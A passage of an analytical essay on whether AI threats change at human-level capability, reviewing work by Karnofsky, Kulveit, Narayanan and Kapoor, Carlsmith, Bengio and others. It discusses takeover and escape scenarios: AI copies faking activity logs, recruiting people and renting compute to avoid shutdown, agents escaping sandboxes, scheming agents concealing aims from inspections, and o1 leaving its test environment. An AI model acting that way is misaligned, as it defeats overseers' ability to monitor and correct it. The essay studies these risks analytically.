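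The 3,000 biologists contribute −0.0030 to the denominator and the newcomer contributes −0.0513, so the median is 0.693 / 0.0543, or about 13 years, which is about 218 years shorter than without the newcomer. Sotos doesn't calculate this median. He says that such a machine is equivalent to 50,000 more people with the means to end civilization, and that that many people will probably have the means before a murderous superintelligence exists.

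He took the 0.05 from a 2008 survey in which researchers gave 5% odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to the other side, he applied it to every year. Spread over the survey's 92-year period, it comes to about 0.056% a year. The table shows how much depends on this number and on how many people already have the means.

| Newcomer's chance per year | Median with 3,000 people | Median with 180,000 people |
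|---|---|---|
| no newcomer | 231 years | 3.85 years |
| one in a million | 231 years, less 28 days | 3.85 years |
| 0.01% | 224 years | 3.85 years |
| 0.056% | 195 years | 3.84 years |
| 5% | 13 years | 3.0 years |

Sotos's figure of 180,000 is a rough count of people with the necessary skill, based on the number of scientists who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If the estimate is right, even a very dangerous superintelligence adds little risk, because people would probably cause a catastrophe soon without it. But the same estimate implies only about a 14% chance of getting from 2015 to 2026 without a catastrophe, so either the world has been lucky or the estimate is too high. Sotos also considers the case where an attack requires a billion dollars as well as knowledge. About 2,755 people and families could afford one, and the median time to a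 catastrophe returns to 251 years. In that case, adding a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would make that time much shorter.

The 28-day result depends on three assumptions. The first is that each actor's chance of success is independent of the others'. A superintelligence that advised all 3,000 biologists would raise everyone's chance at once, which the formula doesn't allow for. The second is that the newcomer uses the same means as everyone else. Sotos's chart of threats has a last row for "new inventions" that only a superintelligence could make, though he thinks it would hardly need them. The third is that defences stay as they are. A biologist's chance is low partly because suppliers, colleagues and police get in the way, and a system that could out-predict all of them would face much weaker obstacles. The arguments about treacherous turns and unlistable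 plans are about whether such a system is possible. The formula takes the answer as an input, S, and converts it into years.

Sotos's practical advice is better supported than the claim in his title. If governments cut the number of people capable of an attack from 3,000 to 30, the median survival time without a superintelligence rises to about 23,000 years. With a 5% annual risk from superintelligence, it is still only 13.5 years, so success against human attackers would make superintelligence the main remaining danger. But the same precautions could also reduce that risk. Sotos points out that even a brilliant plan may require something that does not yet exist, such as seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant virus, and people can still stop the machine before it has them.

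An engineered plague could pass the recovery test without any system above human level, which counts against the claim that new threats begin at that level. It would also pass if its makers used no software at all. In Sotos's account, AI increases the number of people able to try making one, and the size of that increase has to be measured in laboratory trials rather than worked out from theory.

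### Numbers instead of genius

Sotos imagines attackers who each act alone, whereas Holden Karnofsky imagines a very large number acting together. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky sets aside whether AI systems would ever want to fight people and considers whether they would win. He thinks a vastly superior system would, and argues that human-level systems would too if there were enough of them. By human-level he means able to do roughly any intellectual task that a person can do working remotely from a computer.

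There would be enough of them, he says, because developing such a system takes far more computation than running it. His figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power AI would need to do human work. They count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer:

- training the system: 10^30 FLOP
- running one copy: 10^14 FLOP per second
- 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time
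- 10^16 seconds / 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 317 million years

The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the system to run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million and compares it with 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The arithmetic is right, since 317 million is about 6% of roughly five billion people. The figure may understate how many copies could run at once. If training took three months instead of a year, the same machines could run nearly 1.3 billion copies at a time, provided they run a model as efficiently as they train it.

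Karnofsky's inputs are much less certain than his arithmetic. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure reduces the count to 32 million. His training figure is ten times the computation that she expected to be available in 2036. Karnofsky says that her central assumptions, taken together, would give an even larger population, presumably because training would require more computation and so leave more hardware for running copies. The number is large under either set of assumptions. The copies could also earn money and rent more machines, which he thinks could soon bring their number into the billions.

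Switching off the servers may not stop the copies, because Karnofsky expects them to prepare by recruiting people to rent buildings and computers in their own names, or by faking their activity logs so that a company believes they are still working for it. Allowing only a few copies to exist may not help much either, because one system that escapes with a little money can multiply as long as anyone can rent computing power. Karnofsky is describing possibilities, and each assumes that the copies cooperate and keep the secret.

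The effect of numbers on the four tests is less obvious. The systems in this story pass the actor test, but so would a single disloyal copy. If they win, the recovery test is met, but it would be met whoever had won. Numbers matter most to the defence test, because many defences can handle only so much work. A difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind when an attack can outgrow the defence. For example, a bank whose staff can examine 500 suspicious transfers a day can cope with 400 but not 400,000, even if the transfers are no better disguised than before.

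Defenders can run copies too, as Kraus pointed out. Karnofsky considers a version of this objection, in which many companies and governments have AI and so balance one another. He answers that the balance fails if the systems are willing to coordinate and share goals that people don't have. So the argument from numbers depends on whose side the copies take, which the size of their population doesn't determine. Copies may find it easy to cooperate because of their shared origin, but they would also share any flaw that lets people detect or disable them.

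It is also unclear whether 317 million coordinated experts are still human-level. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, Karnofsky's population might count as a superintelligence even though no single copy is better than a good engineer. Someone who draws the line at superintelligence could accept his whole argument and apply that line to the group rather than to each copy. But developers mostly test one system at a time, and testing a single copy would show nothing unusual.

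### Losing control slowly

Karnofsky's story still ends in a fight, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their own societies without one. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The less visible reason is that these systems depend on people. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and because the buyer has been paid for some other useful work.

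AI could undo this arrangement through a series of ordinary decisions:

1. Firms use AI wherever it is better value than a worker. Firms that refuse, or that insist on human approval of every decision, lose business to those that don't.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to wages. Unless governments redistribute much more than they ever have, households have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want.
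3. Workers and employers see this coming and spend less on training, which makes AI the better choice in still more jobs.
4. Governments come to live on taxes on AI profits. They need their citizens less and have less reason to represent them.
5. Companies that gain from the change use their money to influence laws and public opinion, so it becomes harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable or even rich, but they no longer decide what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider either outcome an enormous loss and the extreme case a possible route to extinction.

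None of the five steps requires a system that is better than people. The first step depends on value for money, which has no threshold at human level. Suppose a worker produces work worth 100 and costs 80, leaving the employer 20. A system that produces work worth only 70 but costs 5 leaves the employer 65, so the employer chooses the system.

Human level still matters somewhat in Kulveit and colleagues' account, as a measure of how many jobs AI can do passably rather than how well it does any one of them. They assume that AI will eventually compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. If AI could do only half of that work, displaced workers could move to the other half, just as workers moved to other jobs after earlier waves of automation.

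Kasirzadeh (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) explains that Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt and dire events such as an AI takeover, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken economic and political systems until they collapse. Her accumulative scenario combines manipulation, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and rights violations. Chin similarly defines accumulative loss of control as a gradual weakening that continues until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. He classifies the competence of the AI systems involved as "variable", so no particular level is necessary.

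Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size 10 and suffers a shock of size 6 every few decades. Years of fraud, distrust and unemployment lower its limit to 5. The next shock is no bigger than the last one, but the society collapses. The collapse is sudden even though AI has improved only gradually, or perhaps not at all in the final years.

The example also shows a weakness in any method that sorts threats one at a time, including the four tests. Each fraud or lie in the story is an amplified threat, but together they may pass the recovery test, and nobody who examined them separately would have noticed.

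Jedlička offers the strongest reply to both accounts. He says that in their feedback loops, each change only makes the next one worse, while real societies also push back. People argue about a new technology, organise against it, pass laws and sometimes fight, and he finds it implausible that they would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. But he does not conclude that things will turn out well, because the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives.

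This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that every tool of resistance is also under pressure. For example, voters might ask the state to protect wages while companies spend their AI profits lobbying against it. That explains how resistance might fail but gives little reason to expect that it will. Competitive pressure is strongest between firms in a market. A government that can tax and regulate all of them at once is better able to resist it, at least until it has to compete with rival governments.

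Karnofsky has a different reason for doubt. He notes that civilization came through two world wars and a century of upheaval without seeming to come close to collapse, so he worries much less about unemployment or propaganda than about an outright AI victory. Kulveit and colleagues respond well that in every past upheaval, rulers still needed living, working subjects, and regimes that could not meet basic needs eventually fell. AI could end that dependence. For now it mostly remains, because machines are still poor at physical work and people are needed to grow food.

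Gradual disempowerment fails the actor test because it involves no attacker. It does better on the precedent test because, although tyranny and poverty are old, no society has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people.

### Whether a system can think its way upward

If slow change can be enough to do the damage, less depends on whether AI will ever improve itself explosively. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that it probably won't, and his reasons also move attention from intelligence to what a system has access to. He begins with a formula from Bostrom:

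dI/dt = O / R

I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort put into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If the system works on improving itself, O grows with I. If R also stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which is the intelligence explosion.

Benthall points out that R may grow as well, because the easy improvements come first. If O = I and the system starts at 1, it reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time when R stays at 1. It reaches only 11 if R grows in step with I, and 36 if R grows as the square root of I. Whether the formula gives explosive or slow growth therefore depends on R, which nobody has measured.

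To get some purchase on R, Benthall looks at prediction, which hacking and manipulation both require. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is how likely a hypothesis H seems before any evidence, and P(H|D) is how likely it is given the data D. Benthall considers four ways a system could get better at estimating P(H|D). It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because by definition these are whatever it believes before it learns anything. Finally, it can get better data, but this requires interacting with the outside world. A system that only rewrites its own code can therefore improve only so far. Benthall infers that regulators who control hardware and data storage may matter more to AI risk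 than the people who design algorithms.

Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument", and it has two problems. First, the ceiling could be very high. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* doesn't mention Benthall but makes a point that applies to his argument. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Machines could evidently learn far more from the data they already have, and nothing suggests that improvement must stop when they become as efficient as people. Second, intelligence has no agreed unit, which is Benthall's own complaint about Bostrom's model. Growth that is linear on one scale is exponential on another, so the shape of the curve is little help in predicting when a system could do a particular kind of damage. Even steady growth eventually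 passes any fixed level, including the human one.

Neither objection undermines his emphasis on access. Even if two systems start out equally intelligent, one that can buy computers and collect its own data is in a very different position from one that can only edit its code.

### Power instead of intelligence

The most influential version of this idea appears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is poorly defined and brings no power by itself. Patel (2026) makes a similar point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, arguing that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

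Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, and they compare it to electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean harmless or predictable. But these effects can take decades to arrive, because a better model has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Benefits and dangers arrive when somebody deploys a system, so people can intervene at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes in a summary of their essay, they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work, which is nearly the opposite of the future that Kulveit and colleagues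 fear.

In a few tasks, such as chess, human limits are so severe that machines far outperform people. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tasks are rare, because much of what happens in the world is random and trained people already predict it about as well as anyone can. They make the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

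The prediction compares AI with trained people, particularly in teams and especially with simple automated tools, so a system that beats a lone amateur does not refute it. A narrow win over trained people might not count as meaningful. On persuasion, the prediction covers only getting people to act against their own self-interest, not changing their opinions or getting them to do something harmless to themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, says that events have already falsified the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. Experiments in 2026 in which AI out-persuaded human experts cast doubt on the persuasion prediction, but whether the AI got people to act against their self-interest is debatable.

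The prediction is also unclear about how good the people's tools can be. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human ability includes mastery of tools, including AI, so progress in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. The prediction is bold if "simple" tools exclude models like the one the human team is competing against. But if the team can consult that same model, it can hardly lose, and the prediction rules out very little.

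The fullest answer to the essay comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress. It accepts that some uncertainty is irreducible but sees no reason why the best people alive should be at the limit. In the 1980s, it notes, professional pundits would have seemed to be at the limit of political forecasting. Researchers then found amateurs who did much better, and later found that teams and weighted averages could do better still.

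The group also disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly. Cautious institutions such as hospitals take years to approve a tool, but their staff don't wait for approval. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their employers. In this view, the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. That seems right especially for security, since criminals don't need an institution's approval to use AI. However, a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion gives it very little power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly work will change by 2035.

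The sharpest disagreement is over control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first making its goals match theirs, and that doing so isn't particularly hard. They would rely on audits, monitoring and the old security rule that a program should have no more access than its task requires. They compare this to the defence against phishing, which depends on mail filters and browser warnings rather than on stopping people from writing deceptive emails. The AI Futures Project replies that such measures work against ordinary criminals but not against a national intelligence agency that is targeting you. An organisation with enemies like that also has to make sure its own staff are loyal.

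This is a good reply, but the example is an odd one for people who worry mainly about superintelligence, since intelligence agencies are staffed by humans. These agencies defeat ordinary security because they have money, patience, legal cover and thousands of staff, which amount to power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A system no more intelligent than those staff could be just as hard to stop if it had the same resources.

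Narayanan and Kapoor's framework deals least well with how a system would gain power. They mostly discuss power that people give a system when they deploy it, which people can withhold. The AI Futures Project considers a system that gains power nobody gave it, for instance by breaking into computers or persuading officials to remove a rule. A system would not have to be superhuman to do this, though it would have to be able to act.

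## How tools and agents differ as sources of threat

Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether AI would be safer if it only gave advice and left people to act. Karnofsky opened the argument by criticising the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which he thought assumed that an AGI would act by itself. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of his critique, describes an alternative he called "tool" AI.

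His model is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky divides such a program into two steps:

1. Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed set of data.
2. Show the user that action, its likely consequences and the best alternatives.

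Like a tool, an agent first calculates which action to take, but it then carries out that action. Programmers who can separate these two steps can choose which kind of system to build. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, because it only displays the result of a calculation. He expected AGI to be a tool by default, as most software was, and thought a tool AGI could even help people work out how to make agents safe.

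He also considered the objection that a tool must act to gather data. He replied that it could instead recommend what data to collect, and that people could drop particular checks once experience showed that the process worked. This last point is a larger concession than it seems, because each dropped check makes the tool a little more like an agent.

### Answers people cannot check

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* argues that the second step is much harder than it sounds. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted, and after a dozen answers like these, the user is acting on trust.

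In both examples, a laboratory can make the protein and test it, so people can check the answer without knowing how the program found it. They have no such test for a plan to restructure a country's economy. People keep real control of a tool only where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or where a wrong answer does little damage.

Developers could reward the program for answers that users understand, but Yudkowsky expects this to go wrong too. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and in despair he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost.

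This can happen only if the program predicts how the user will react and takes the reaction into account when choosing its answer. Google Maps scores routes, not the effect of displaying them. But a company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings rewards it for the effect its answers have on readers, even if it can only write text. The chatbot is still a tool in that people take all the actions, but Karnofsky's reason for trusting tools no longer applies to it.

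### Plans that call for an agent

*Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises four forms a very capable system could take. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for another, a sovereign pursues its goals without waiting for commands, and a tool has no goals. Bostrom thinks each form could more or less do the work of the others, so they differ more in how people might control them than in what they could achieve.

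The guide distinguishes how far a system pursues goals from how much control people keep over what it does, two properties that the word "agent" tends to conflate. An oracle might have goals that it can pursue only through its answers. Conversely, a program that turns scientific papers into popular books all day needs no supervision but doesn't pursue any particular outcome.

A tool without goals might still be dangerous because of how it searches for plans. *Superintelligence 16*, the next instalment of the guide, includes a reader's summary of Bostrom's view that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. *Tools want to become agents* gives a more specific argument:

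1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available.
2. The best plan makes the most effective use of those resources.
3. The tool is one of them, and perhaps the most powerful.
4. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

This need not be explicit in the plan, which might have the user consult the tool so often that the tool is effectively in charge. One commenter objects that a tool instructed to make a million paperclips and stop would not turn itself into an agent that never stops. The reply is that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains.

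A tool can produce a dangerous plan without any intent, but the plan does nothing until someone follows it. An administrator might ask a tool for the fastest way to fix a flaw on 10,000 hospital computers. Writing to the hospitals would take six weeks, while breaking into the computers through the flaw and installing the fix would take an afternoon, so a tool that scores plans only by speed would rank the break-in first. The administrator will refuse if she reads "break in", but she may not notice what the plan does if it arrives as 4,000 lines of configuration changes. Whether she catches the danger depends on the gap between the tool's capabilities and hers.

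### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will lead firms to remove the person anyway. Suppose that a person and an AI system each spend ten minutes on a decision. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the decision takes 10.1 minutes, about half as long as before. Without the person, it takes six seconds. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, so a firm gains more by removing them.

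People may also stop adding anything useful to a tool's work. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players work with chess programs. At first the players chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and how long to compute. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. But as he acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent learns when not to act, which people worried about safety doubt. Most of the actions he thinks improve intelligence happen inside the computer, so a developer could let a system choose its own training examples without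 letting it send an email.

His economic argument has held up better. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* treats the dispute as a set of forecasts, and for some years Karnofsky's seemed accurate, because language models became very general while mostly answering questions. Developers now train them to act, largely because customers want it, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the supplement to their book. Karnofsky had once suspected that the tool-agent distinction explained why so few experts worried about misaligned AI. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), published by his foundation, Open Philanthropy, he wrote that getting to know the field had changed his view.

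Turning a tool into an agent can also be easy, since a short program that runs the model's suggestions as commands and feeds back the results may be enough. Whether a model is a tool therefore depends partly on the software around it, which the model's developer may not control. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that planning tools may be harmless by themselves but will speed things up when agents arrive.

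### Superhuman services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the most developed case that AI can have superhuman ability without being an agent. He thinks studies of superintelligence took their picture of a rational, goal-driven mind from an idealised model of human decision-makers. People want services from AI, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Developers can build a separate system for each service and limit its task, time and resources. Developing new services is itself one of these services, so the collection could eventually do everything expected of a superintelligence, and improve quickly, without any one system having long-term goals.

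If Drexler is right, superhuman AI need not pass the actor test, but misuse would still be a danger. A criminal could hire a superhuman hacking service much as criminals now hire human hackers.

One objection is Gwern's, that whoever connects the services becomes the slowest part of the process, so competitors will automate that job too. Another is that many services joined together may pursue a goal that none of them has separately, just as a company pursues profit although its payroll department doesn't. A third is that Drexler's picture suggests separate products, but since 2019 single language models have come to translate, write code and answer chemistry questions. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because a model with broad knowledge doesn't need a broad goal and can still do a million short, separate jobs.

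### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks what a system would need before it could take power from people on its own account. He names three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
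- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to show what it would gain by acquiring power or avoiding shutdown.

The first condition requires superhuman ability in certain domains, but not human-level ability at everything. Carlsmith says it requires neither AGI nor superintelligence.

Without advanced capability, a system may still try to gain power, but people can probably stop it. Without agentic planning, a system's abilities are a tool for people to use or misuse. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not planning agentically unless it chose the plan to promote an objective of its own. Without strategic awareness, a system can still plan very well in a narrow domain. AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it cannot consider whether someone might switch it off.

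Carlsmith compares harm from AI systems that don't seek power to a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He thinks people can contain this harm more easily than harm from power-seeking systems, because systems that don't seek power are limited to what they already have. This is reassuring only if they have little. A system that runs an electrical grid could do enormous damage through a simple error, without seeking any more power.

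His definition of an agent also differs from the everyday one, because a system that can only answer questions counts as an agent if it chooses its answers to promote an objective. Such a system would still be an agent without access to the world, though it could do less harm.

### Levels of autonomy

Besides the performance levels described earlier, *Levels of AGI* has a scale for how much people let a system do, with examples of the risks each step introduces.

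| Level of autonomy | Division of work | New risks listed by Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | People do everything | none |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | excessive trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
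| 3. Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does smaller tasks | widespread ennui, mass loss of jobs, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5. Agent | AI works with full autonomy | misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but does not require it, so people might reasonably keep a superintelligence at the level of a consultant. They expected full autonomy to suit only systems at the Exceptional level of AGI or above, but companies did not wait for such systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 chose their own actions while researchers still disagreed about whether AGI existed. The table also places misalignment at too high a level of autonomy, since a consultant trained on users' ratings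 can already learn to please people instead of informing them.

### One program in four forms

A program that finds software flaws shows how autonomy and ability affect a threat separately. In this example, which uses invented figures, "below human" means worse than a competent security researcher, and "superhuman" means better than the best of them.

| Form | Threat actor | What limits the harm | Main defence | Tests met |
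|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below-human tool | A person | The attacker's time and skill | Fixing known flaws promptly | None |
| Below-human agent | A person, or the program if it exceeds its task | Its access, its budget and its obvious mistakes | Isolation, monitoring and shutdown | Actor test, if it exceeds its task |
| Superhuman tool | A person | Who can use it, and how fast they can act | Giving it to defenders first | Defence test, until defenders catch up |
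| Superhuman agent | A person, or the program if it exceeds its task | Hardware, money and physical access that it cannot get through software | Physical separation and equally capable monitors | Defence test; actor test, if it exceeds its task; recovery test, only if the damage is permanent |

Suppose the below-human tool reports 100 possible flaws, of which five are real, and an attacker needs an hour to check each report. Finding each real flaw then takes an average of 20 hours of skilled work. This modest help to the attacker is a clear case of an amplified threat.

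An agent below human level does the checking itself. If it fails 999 times in 1,000, it will still get into 50 of 50,000 computers without anyone spending an hour on it. When a criminal has chosen the targets, the agent increases a threat that already exists. When a company has asked the agent to examine the company's network and the agent moves on to someone else's, the agent is the threat actor, although any competent researcher could do better work. A partial precedent is the self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988, which spread much further than he intended and disrupted thousands of computers. But it followed a fixed routine and could not decide to attack something new.

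The superhuman tool finds 40 serious zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in a widely used program in a single day. People can check these findings by running the attacks on a test machine, so Yudkowsky's worry about unverifiable answers hardly applies. But they can no longer assume that software is reasonably safe when good reviewers have found nothing wrong with it. If the program's maintainers can fix ten flaws a week, they need the tool four weeks before attackers get it. The defence test is therefore met for a period whose length depends on who has access.

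The superhuman agent might escape the isolation that contained the weaker agent, a problem that neither ability nor autonomy creates alone. That isolation is software, and it may have the kind of flaw this agent finds better than anyone else. Defenders would have to rely on barriers that aren't software, or on other systems that can recognise what the agent is doing. But a break-in is an old kind of harm, and victims can usually rebuild their networks, so this agent doesn't automatically meet the precedent or recovery tests.

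Moving from tool to agent affects the actor test, and moving from below-human to superhuman intelligence affects the defence test. The view that threats change only above human level therefore leaves out the change from tool to agent.

### Whether capable agents pursue goals steadily

An agent that exceeds its task could do so in pursuit of a steady aim of its own, or it could simply blunder. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, January 2026) tries to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. It splits a model's error into two parts:

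error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is a mistake that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is how much the attempts differ. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A clock that always runs five minutes fast has an error of 25 (in squared minutes), all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A clock that is five minutes fast half the time and five minutes slow the other half also has an error of 25, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first clock.

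Hägele and colleagues ran models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen3 family repeatedly on the same tasks, including science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step. In every setting, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no better or even worse. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a misaligned goal.

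Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model improves in every respect. Suppose a larger model cuts bias² from 16 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4. It is more consistent and its total error falls from 25 to 5, but its incoherence rises from 36% to 80%. Tests with known right answers also reveal little about hidden goals. A system waiting for an opportunity to turn on its overseers would answer the science questions correctly, so its hidden goal would not show up as error.

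*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts nearly the opposite, that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Both claims could be true, since an agent may push hard past obstacles but choose erratically how to do so. This single episode shows that a model can persist, but not whether it would pursue the same goal next time.

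The difference matters for defence because incoherence makes a scheming agent easier to detect but doesn't protect against accidents. A treacherous turn requires consistent concealment. If a scheming agent hides its aims in 99% of inspections, and its lapses are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of passing 100 inspections without a slip. An agent that accidentally takes a destructive action once in 10,000 tasks will do so about 100 times in a million tasks, with no motive for investigators to discover and perhaps no pattern to warn them.

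### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, wants to build very capable systems that don't pursue goals in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes instead of imitating people or trying to please them. One part forms theories about the world, and another uses them to answer questions. Karnofsky's tool only left out the step of acting, while Bengio and his colleagues also want to train the system so that it has no stake in how people use its answers.

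Both parts are supposed to keep track of their uncertainty. To judge a proposed action, the system would average over many theories:

P(harm | action, data) = sum over all theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose the data leave three theories with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. An action is harmless under the first, has a 1% chance of causing harm under the second, and has a 60% chance under the third. Its overall chance of causing harm is 0 + 0.0025 + 0.03, or 3.25%. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate no risk, but one that weighed all three and had a 1% limit on risk would block the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI this way as a guardrail for agents, and also to help human scientists with their research.

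In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, with about $30 million to develop the idea. He told The Guardian that it aimed first to demonstrate the method, starting from openly available models, and then to persuade governments or companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. He also said that the guardrail would have to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That will be hard to achieve, because companies are spending far more than $30 million on agents.

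*Superintelligence 15* quotes an older doubt from Yudkowsky, that even a system built only to answer questions needs goals to decide how to think. It has to search for good explanations, and to that extent it is already optimising something. Supporters of Bengio's position can answer that searching for a better theory need not lead a system to try to make the world more convenient for itself, as long as training never rewards it for what happens after people read its answers. Nobody has shown that this would hold for a system of superhuman ability.

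Even if it did, people could use the system as part of an agent. Someone could ask it which action would make a given outcome most likely, then have a short program take that action, report the result and repeat the question. The combined system would pursue a goal even though the model itself had none. A guardrail could block the dangerous steps as long as it stayed in place, but a user in a hurry would have the same reason to remove it that Gwern's trading firms have to remove the person.

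## Experiments in tasks where machines already outperform people

Nobody can yet test a system that outperforms people at everything, but machines passed the best people at a few tasks years ago. If threats change in kind at human level, something should change in these tasks at the moment the machine overtakes people. For example, people might suddenly lose the ability to check its work or to beat it.

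### Chess and Go

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into an expected score (a draw counts as half a win):

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that the rating scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. The formula for the expected score doesn't depend on which player is human. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882. Against a program rated 3282, that player should score 1 / (1 + 10^1), or about 9%. At a gap of 800 points, the expected score falls to about 1%.

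Chess programs took a long time to pass through the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that they took about 49 years to go from beginner level, a rating of roughly 800, to superhuman play, gaining an average of 42 points a year. It places the best programs of its time about 11 years after that, so programs became superhuman in about 2009 at the latest. *AI in Chess* (2026), a compilation on a personal website, puts today's best program about 820 points above the best person. If so, programs have gained at most about 48 points a year since becoming superhuman, close to their earlier pace.

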